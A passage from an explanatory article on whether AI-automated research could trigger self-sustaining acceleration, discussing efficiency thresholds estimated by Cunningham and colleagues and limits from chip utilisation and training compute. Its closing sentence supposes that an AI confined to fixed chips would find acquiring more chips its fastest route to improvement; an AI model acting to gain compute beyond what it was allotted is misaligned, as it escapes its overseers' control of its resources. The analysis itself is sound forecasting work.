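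The threshold depends on uncertain estimates. If software efficiency improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the same growth in research inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The 9% estimate would then be above it, but 3% would not. The recent jump in computing for AI researchers would raise the threshold if it means research inputs are growing faster than assumed, because each unit of effort would then be producing less. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is probably not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback loop is getting stronger.

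An acceleration could also stop soon after it started. AI is likely to be best at work that a computer can check quickly, such as making programs run faster on a chip. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double the output. And if two stages of training use equal amounts of computing, eliminating all the computing in one stage only halves the total.

The amount of training compute could also limit how much better algorithms help. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms help only up to the level that the training compute can support. With compute at 100 units, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles ability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp cutoff. But if most future gains resemble the transformer's, an AI confined to a fixed set of chips would make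 smaller and smaller improvements, and getting more chips would become the fastest way for it to improve.
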